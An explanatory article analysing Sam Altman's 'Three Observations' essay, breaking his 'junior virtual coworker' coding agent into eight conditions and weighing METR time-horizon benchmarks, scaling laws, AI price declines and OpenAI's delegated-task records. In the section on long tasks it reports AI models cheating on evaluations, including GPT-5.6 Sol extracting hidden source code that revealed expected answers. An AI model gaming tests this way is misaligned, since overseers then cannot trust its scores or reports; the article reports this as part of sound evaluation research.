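# Sam Altman's "relatively junior virtual coworker": the software agent described in "Three Observations"

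## What Altman described, and what would count as meeting it

On 9 February 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *Three Observations*, an essay on his personal blog about the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) and their likely effects on society. One passage describes a software engineering agent, or coding agent, which is an AI model that uses tools such as a terminal, files and tests to work through a programming task in many steps. Altman asks readers to imagine that this agent can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. He calls it a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker", and then asks readers to imagine a thousand such agents, or a million.

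BGR's *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025) noted that OpenAI had released its first agents, Operator and Deep Research, only weeks earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) mentioned that the company was also in talks over a $40 billion funding round. The commentator M.G. Siegler observed that the essay was apparently a personal post but read like an official OpenAI one. Altman writes "we" throughout, so his expectations are hard to separate from the company's.

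Altman begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he calls a "weakly defined term" and uses to mean a system that can handle increasingly hard problems in many fields "at human level". He adds in a footnote that he does not mean to change the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. Nobody could test a system against his own definition, since he does not say which humans set the level or how many fields are enough. His description of the coding agent is much closer to a specification.

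Altman introduces the agent late in his argument. He first makes three economic claims, about how AI improves with more computing power, how fast it gets cheaper, and how much extra intelligence is worth. If these continue to hold, he writes, the effects on society will be significant. He then says that agents "will eventually feel like virtual co-workers", and gives the example of a software engineer. He uses "eventually" again when describing the agent itself, and presents most of that description as something to "imagine".

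A month earlier, in *Reflections*, Altman wrote that 2025 might bring the first agents to "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. He did not specify how capable those agents would be, and one that reliably finished half-hour jobs could change a company's output while being far from able to do two days of an engineer's work. *Three Observations* does specify the level of ability, but it gives no date for reaching it. Altman expected people to spend 2025 mostly as they had spent 2024, and the year he names for the wider effects of AI is 2035. The lack of such an agent by the end of 2026 therefore could not have refuted him, though an early arrival can confirm him.

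### Eight conditions

The passage breaks down into eight conditions. Altman proposed no tests for them, so the right-hand column gives the kind of evidence that would show whether each has been met.

| Condition | Evidence that would show it met |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent does most things such an engineer does | Success on a sample of the engineer's real work, drawn from every part of the job |
| 2. It works to the standard of someone with a few years' experience at a top company | Reviewers at such a company accept its work about as often as that engineer's |
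| 3. It handles tasks of up to a couple of days, about 16 working hours | Success on tasks that take the engineer 16 hours, as well as on shorter ones |
| 4. It does not have the biggest new ideas | Project histories in which people supply the main ideas |
| 5. It needs lots of human supervision and direction | Records of the hours people spend specifying, steering, checking and correcting |
| 6. It is great at some things and surprisingly bad at others | Success rates that differ widely between kinds of task of similar length |
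| 7. A thousand or a million copies work | Deployments of that size whose useful output grows with the number of agents |
| 8. Such agents exist in every field of knowledge work | The same tests, passed in fields such as law and accounting |

"Most things" in the first condition could mean most tasks or most working hours. Suppose an engineer's week consists of nine one-hour fixes and two 16-hour features. An agent that completes all the fixes but neither feature has done 82% of the tasks and 22% of the hours. The two percentages differ greatly only when success falls as tasks get longer, which is usual but not universal. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming work. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported this finding in a January note on the limits of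 its own methods.

Conditions 4 to 6 are concessions. They make the threshold easier to reach, because an agent that takes its ideas from others, needs human help and sometimes fails unexpectedly still qualifies. They also make the claim harder to refute, because an absurd mistake is an instance of condition 6 and evidence that engineers must check everything confirms condition 5.

This protection has limits. An agent that is surprisingly bad at most of the job fails condition 1. Supervising the agent also has to take less work than doing the job without it, or there is little point in having the coworker. Altman gives no figure for "lots" of supervision, so an agent that needs ten minutes of an engineer's day and one that needs five hours both fit his description. An agent could fail condition 4 only by being better than he described.

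Unevenness, at least, can be measured. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks overall without human help. The rate was 79% for checks on training runs, but agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI used the word "jagged" in the title of its November study of how coding agents affect its research, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

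The last two conditions are the most loosely worded. Altman asks readers to imagine the copies, but he does not say that a thousand agents would do the work of a thousand engineers. Whether they could depends on whether the work can be split into independent parts. METR points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system, however, can be a long chain in which each fix exposes the next fault. Supervision also grows with the number of agents, so if one person can look after ten, a million agents need 100,000 supervisors.

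Altman does not say whether agents in other fields must also manage two-day tasks. In the January note, METR estimated that the tasks models could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research.

### AGI, whole jobs and lines of code

People easily confuse this threshold with larger claims. SiliconANGLE reported the limits in conditions 4 to 6 as limits of AGI, but Altman was describing the software agent. The agent works in one field, on tasks of limited length. Only condition 8 brings it near his definition of AGI, and even then the two-day limit and the heavy supervision may remain.

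The agent also does not replace an engineer. BGR noted that Altman never wrote that it would take a person's job, although the reviewer thought he might as well have. A job lasts for years and includes projects much longer than two days, accumulated knowledge of a particular system, and dealings with other people that no automatic test can score. An agent could take over most of the two-day tasks and still leave someone employed to choose them, connect them and take responsibility for the result. Altman described roughly this change in January 2026, when he told developers that engineers were moving from writing code by hand towards directing models, according to *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026).

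The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor substitute for either measure. If engineers cut a project into twenty-minute pieces and review each one before asking for the next, a model can write all the code without meeting any part of condition 3. Conversely, an agent might spend the equivalent of two days tracking down a bug and change only four lines.

OpenAI has since set itself a similar goal, an automated "research intern", and announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had reached it. The company describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This closely matches the supervision and task length Altman described, but not the breadth. "Well-defined" excludes deciding what the task is, and "including" requires only that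 some tasks of that length succeed, so a system could meet OpenAI's target without being the coworker Altman described.

### Two days of work, at what success rate?

Conditions 2 and 3 need a unit of measurement, and the usual one is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR. They paid professionals to attempt a set of tasks, recorded how long the successful attempts took, ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each agent:

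p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent runs unattended. The agent usually finishes several times faster, when it finishes at all. The 16 hours also reflect the pace of someone new to the task rather than an established employee. METR's professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, which suits condition 2 well enough, but they were new to each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues tried a small set of real issues from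 METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take an insider about one to three hours. Altman's engineer has spent a few years at the company or one like it, and Altman does not say whether the "couple of days" is how long the work would take an insider.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's data on its internal work, and put the benchmark figure 33 times higher at 80% success. By May 2026 METR was also warning that, with its existing tasks, its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, which is about the length Altman chose. In March, METR (2026) had reported that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.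 In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Altman gives no success rate, which is probably the most important gap in the passage. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. By that ratio, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks would need a 50% horizon of 64 to 96 hours.

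Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation for the drop. If an agent runs a constant risk of fatal error for every minute of human work in a task, its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. On this model the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Ord presents the model as a rough fit to one set of tasks, and its 80% horizon is a somewhat larger fraction of the 50% horizon than Kwa and colleagues measured.

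The right comparison is with people, who also fail. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the METR study, 286 succeeded, though METR says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Ord noticed that human success rates seemed to fall more slowly with task length than his model predicts, perhaps because people are better at recovering from their own earlier mistakes.

Suppose a team gives an agent five tasks in a row that would each take an engineer two working days, ten days in all, and needs all five to come out right. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is the single-task success rate raised to the fifth power. The table shows this chance and also what happens when a supervisor catches nine in ten failures and redoes those tasks by hand, taking two days for each.

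| Success rate per task | All five right, no supervisor | All five right, with supervisor | Average time spent on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 77% | 4.5 days |
| 80% | 33% | 90% | 1.8 days |
| 95% | 77% | 98% | about half a day |

With this supervisor, the 50% agent does as well as a 95% agent working alone. This takes the supervisor four and a half of the ten days, plus the time to write instructions and check all five results. Condition 5 therefore matters a great deal in Altman's description. Even a mediocre agent delivers with enough supervision, so the agent has to be judged by how much human time is left over.

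Sending a failed task back to the agent takes less work than redoing it. At an 80% success rate, a supervisor who catches every failure and allows one retry raises the chance of success to 96% for each task and 82% for all five. These figures assume that the second attempt is independent of the first, which often isn't true. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the last group. For the tasks that always fail, someone has to change the instructions or take over.

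The other difficulty is catching failures. If a broken program fails its tests at once, checking takes little effort and a modest success rate may be good enough. Where mistakes are both serious and hard to see, METR suggests that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Longer horizons do not remove the problem, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

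## The three economic claims behind the agent

Altman's three economic claims support his description of the agent. If AI improves predictably as companies put more resources into it, an agent could reach the level of a junior engineer. If the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, a thousand or a million copies become affordable. If extra intelligence is valuable enough, investors will keep funding improvements.

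### Intelligence as the log of resources

The first claim fits in a short formula:

I = k · log R

Here I is the intelligence of a model, R is the resources that go into it, and k is a constant that depends on the units. The main resources are data, training compute (the calculations needed to build the model) and inference compute (the calculations needed to run it). Because of the logarithm, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take 100 times and three take 1,000 times. Altman still thinks progress is dependable, and he cites scaling laws as the reason.

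A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as computing power and data grow. The error is measured during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a short word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

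The podcast CoRecursive illustrated the pattern with charts from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The charts show loss falling as a power law in compute, data and model size. The paper's exponent for compute was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by about 11%. If the loss starts at 1, the first three drops are 0.109, 0.097 and 0.086. Over a few such steps, loss plotted against log R looks much like a straight line, which is presumably where Altman's logarithm comes from.

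However, prediction error is not intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Suppose every tenfold increase in resources (R) doubled the length of the tasks an agent could finish. The same agents' intelligence would rise with log R, as Altman says, if measured in doublings of task length, but as R to the power 0.3 if measured in hours.

The best recent data on loss come from OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the figures. The right-hand column below converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the correct token.

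| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The multiple depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

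The chart plots loss against time rather than resources, so it does not test Altman's formula directly. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If compute had grown at a steady rate, a power law would have made the yearly drops slightly smaller. They became much larger, so either resources grew much faster than before or each unit of compute achieved more.

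Some evidence for better use of compute comes from another company, Anthropic. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10^26 operations in training, and often far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models were among the most capable of their time. A formula that counts only resources leaves out such improvements in method. They could be included by writing I = k · log(A · R), where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so that doubling A raises I as much as doubling R.

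A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress all at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. The post also relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores, and its test sample is small. The post argues that this probably doesn't explain the break. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though Techkoll reports that METR found the change less clear there.

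Models improved a great deal during the flat years, which is the bigger problem for equating loss with intelligence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on this stage at all.

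In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the gap using reasoning models that anyone can download. When loss was held equal, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores in the whole group. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This would help explain why its capability index and Epoch's show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. It also supports Altman's inclusion of inference compute among the resources. Scaling laws support his view that more resources bring steady gains, but the precise relationship they describe is between resources and prediction error. Neither scaling laws nor OpenAI's data show what resources it would take to get from an agent that handles two-hour tasks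 to one that handles two-day tasks.

### A tenfold fall in cost each year

The second claim is easier to check. Altman compares its factor of 10 a year with Moore's law, which he states as a doubling every 18 months, or a factor of about 1.6 a year. Over three years, Moore's law compounds to a factor of 4 and Altman's rate to a factor of 1,000.

Altman's example is the price per token, which he says fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list prices do not support that figure for GPT-4o, but they fit it much better for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

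| Model | Input price | Output price | Fall from GPT-4 (input, output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6-fold, 4-fold |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | $2.50 | $10 | 12-fold, 6-fold |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold, 100-fold |

The figure of 150 is exactly halfway between the mini model's two ratios, so Altman probably had that model in mind. Even then, the comparison slightly overstates the fall in price for a "given level of AI", because GPT-4o mini was not quite at GPT-4's level. OpenAI reported scores of 82% for GPT-4o mini and 86.4% for GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A 150-fold fall in 16 months would also be about 43-fold a year, far above the rate the example is meant to illustrate.

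The general rate still holds after the correction. EconoTimes' *Epoch AI Data Show a 99.5% Drop in Prices* finds that prices for the cheapest listed models scoring at least 86 on MMLU fell 200-fold between March 2023 and February 2025, or about 16-fold a year.

Newer estimates range from well above Altman's rate to well below it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put this at six times the pace at which computing power became cheaper. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, picked out a more extreme example from the Epoch AI report. In January 2025, scoring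 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimated that the cost per task fell 30-fold in a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analyzed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and reached a very different result. When Zhu followed the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, they roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

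These results probably differ mainly because they describe different buyers. Roodman's buyer needs a fixed score and switches to whichever model delivers it most cheaply. Zhu's figures cover the whole market, where many sellers charge more than the cheapest rival of similar quality. Altman's wording matches Roodman's method, and on that reading his tenfold figure is about right, even a little low. But Zhu also found that removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the quality-adjusted rate, which was 0.73 log points a year, by 0.49. A cheap model trained on the test questions looks like better value than it is. Also, none of Roodman's five benchmarks tests an agent on a long programming task, so the 13-fold rate may not apply to the coworker.

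Bills can also rise while prices fall. If the price of a token drops to a tenth and customers use 30 times as many tokens, they spend three times as much. CatalystNeuro explains this with the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Cheaper AI makes more tasks worth handing over to it. Many customers also spend their savings on a better model instead of paying less for last year's ability. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, wrote in 2026 that stories were circulating about companies surprised by their staff's AI bills. Altman expected much more use as prices fell, so higher bills are consistent with his claim, but they matter to an employer deciding how many agents to run.

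### Value that outgrows the cost

The third observation is that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Altman concludes from this that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. Without the third observation, the first would be a reason to stop spending at some point, since each equal gain in intelligence costs a multiple of the one before.

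The argument depends on how fast value grows. Choose units so that I is the natural logarithm of R, and suppose first that value V is merely exponential in intelligence:

V = e^(a·I) = R^a

Whether returns diminish or grow depends on the exponent a. If a is 0.5, ten times the spending yields 3.2 times the value, so returns diminish and investment eventually stops paying. If a is 1.2, the same increase yields 16 times the value, and each round of investment is more worthwhile than the last. Exponential value would therefore be enough for Altman's conclusion if a is above 1. Super-exponential value makes that condition unnecessary because it eventually outgrows every fixed power of R.

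But "eventually" could be a long way off. In one super-exponential case, V = 10^(0.1·I²), where I is now the base-10 logarithm of R. The table shows how much each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the value.

| Tenfold increase in spending | Exponential, a = 0.5 | Exponential, a = 1.2 | Super-exponential example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.2 | 16 | 1.3 |
| Third | 3.2 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Fifth | 3.2 | 16 | 7.9 |
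| Seventh | 3.2 | 16 | 20 |

In this example, value grows more slowly than spending for the first five tenfold increases, which raise spending 100,000-fold. An investor could run out of money before value began to grow faster than spending. The claim also has the problem of units, since "linearly increasing" means little without a scale for intelligence. A testable version would leave out intelligence and predict that ten times the resources produce more than ten times the value.

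Altman offers no evidence that they do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that tasks which are essential but hard to improve can hold back growth even when AI makes everything else cheap. Supervising the agent could be such a task, because smarter or more numerous agents add less once human attention runs short. The paper also describes conditions under which growth could explode, such as AI fully automating the production of new ideas. That is the more promising defence of Altman's claim, but it requires much more than a junior coworker who lacks the biggest new ideas.

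OpenAI's loss data offer Altman some indirect support. Between GPT-4 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 40% to 47%. A modest improvement in prediction can evidently accompany a very large improvement in what a model can do. But reinforcement learning also contributed, and a mathematical breakthrough has no obvious monetary value.

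AI's value to society also differs from the income it produces for investors. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. If AI's benefits spread the same way, and competition keeps cutting the price of each level of ability, most of the value will go to users. Investment could then become unprofitable even while AI was making society much richer.

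Shareholders became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

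The sell-off is weak evidence about whether value is super-exponential. Share prices reflect interest rates, politics and the profits that investors expect from particular companies, so they can fall while the technology improves and its customers spend more. The years of heavy investment before the sell-off didn't prove the claim either, since they showed only that investors expected high returns. But the sell-off is relevant to Altman's conclusion about investment, because exponential growth in spending needs financing, and lenders and shareholders can refuse to provide it long before returns to society run out.

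### Capital, labour and a "compute budget"

Altman writes that technology has tended to improve health and prosperity on average, but that greater equality does not follow automatically. He adds that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", which may require early intervention. This worry fits his description of the agent, because a company that can rent a thousand virtual engineers has less need to bargain with human ones.

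Altman mentions two remedies. One is to drive the cost of intelligence as low as possible. The other, which he offers as an example of a strange-sounding idea, is a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He does not say how large it would be, who would pay for it or whether people could sell their share.

Altman's three claims have mixed implications for how well a compute budget would work. If the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold each year, a fixed sum would buy 1,000 times as much of it after three years. If intelligence grows with the log of resources, a company with 1,000 times an individual's compute would be only three equal steps ahead in intelligence. But if value is super-exponential in intelligence, those three steps could be worth an enormous amount, and the income gap could keep widening even as everyone's allowance bought more. A compute budget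 would also give people the use of AI without a wage or a share in the companies that own it. People who could not sell their allowance or earn money with it would still depend on employers, investors or the state for an income.

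## How much of an engineer's work agents can finish alone

Altman's coworker handles tasks of up to a couple of days, and METR's benchmark is the longest record of agents' progress toward that. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version METR used until May 2026, which had 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each scored automatically by a program. About four engineers attempted a typical task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. These times are for experienced engineers who are new to the project. METR runs each agent six times per task, and reviewers look for cheating before anyone fits the success curve.

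### From 50 minutes to a working week

The table shows how METR's estimates have grown since Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure. The last row comes from METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
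|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

Going from 50 minutes to 16 hours takes 4.3 doublings. At the pace METR first measured, one doubling every seven months, that would have taken 30 months. At the 3.6-month doubling time in the November update, it would have taken 15 months. The two Claude models came out about 14 months apart.

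Agents improved faster than even specialists expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours, about a working week. By early March, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

On the benchmark, agents are well past Altman's two days at 50% success, but a manager would probably want better odds. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged that leading models with 50% horizons of 16 hours or more had 80% horizons of 3 to 4 hours. That is close to the four- to sixfold gap in the original study. If the same gap applies to GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours, and it would complete about 70% of 16-hour tasks. At the current pace, agents would reach 80% on those tasks in roughly another two and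 a half to four and a half months.

### What a benchmark success is worth

These estimates become less certain as the tasks get longer. Cotra's essay says METR's older suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human completion times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of them are expert values, because METR lacked enough valid human attempts, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the new suite are estimates.

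In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. GPT-6 Astra's horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The estimates changed less when METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), most of the new estimates for 14 models fell within the old confidence intervals.

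The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian accept that growth has been exponential, but they question the METR curve's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then increased almost steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the progress before 2025 look less impressive, since GPT-4 started at about 4 minutes. It barely weakens the later figures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes.

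Cheating is a more serious problem for long tasks. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method to get a better score. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating runs. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring programs had passed.

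Colleagues may reject even honest solutions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a result from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. Maintainers of such projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, mainly because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. This matters for condition 2, that reviewers accept the work. If the same proportion applied to 16-hour tasks, GPT-6 Astra's 70% would become 35%. That is probably too harsh. The finding predates the autumn's models, engineers' first drafts don't always pass review either, and a reviewer's comments are often easy to act on.

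Agents do best when they can check every detail of their work. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark is an extreme case, in which an agent can run an existing program but cannot see its source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. In spring 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI guessed would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Cotra mentions similar but imperfect successes with a web browser and a C compiler. The length of a job alone is clearly no longer the obstacle. But an agent in MirrorCode can settle any question about what the new program should do by running the original, and few engineers get instructions that complete.

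The November update describes how models perform without such a reference. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on the design task. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so nobody can yet say how quickly the scores will rise. Altman doesn't expect his coworker to have the biggest new ideas, but an engineer with a few years' experience has to decide what a useful test would be.

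### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

Records of delegated tasks avoid some of these problems because people chose the work because they wanted it done. OpenAI published the most detailed set in November 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for work agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a human would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
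|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents therefore finished over a third of the tasks that would fill between half a day and a full day. To compare this with METR's results, one can place each October figure at the middle of its range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's type of curve through the two points. This gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and a success rate of about 21% on 16-hour tasks. The 16-hour estimate extrapolates far from only two data points, but it is so far below the benchmark's 70% that a modest error would still leave a large gap.

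Success rates also vary widely by task, from 79% on checks of training runs to 25% on complex coding for inference. Both tasks are ordinary parts of the job at an AI company. The agent would be a capable coworker for an engineer who spent all day checking training runs, but one who spent the day on complex inference code would have to fix or redo most of its work.

According to its September post, OpenAI measured success in the first half of the year with an AI classifier that read the sessions, estimated how long a human would have needed and judged the outcome. OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome was unclear. The post also reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention, as condition 5 would suggest.

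The records are consistent with the post's claim that OpenAI now has its automated "research intern". The definition requires only some successes on tasks of a few days, under human direction. A system meets it if it completes about one in five two-day tasks by itself, and more with help, as this one does. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much more ambitious.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by phase of AI research, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. Coding was the largest share in January, and by August technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown noticeably. Agents had become so good at troubleshooting that one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still made most of the decisions.

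Anthropic measures something slightly different. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a broad prompt under supervision, so some of that work needed help. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so it measures "most things" in hours rather than number of tasks, and 26% is well short of most. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

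### Naam's argument and the replies to it

Naam argues from such records that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Faisal reports that Naam put the horizon for real work, at 80% success, at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates for the same companies' models were 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam also found that the gap had widened since June.

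The curve through OpenAI's two October figures also gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, up from 13 minutes in March by the same calculation. Over the same period, the 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. By this rough estimate, the length of task agents could finish half the time grew quickly, while the length they could finish reliably hardly changed. Naam's case is strong on reliability but much weaker as a claim that progress in real work has been slow.

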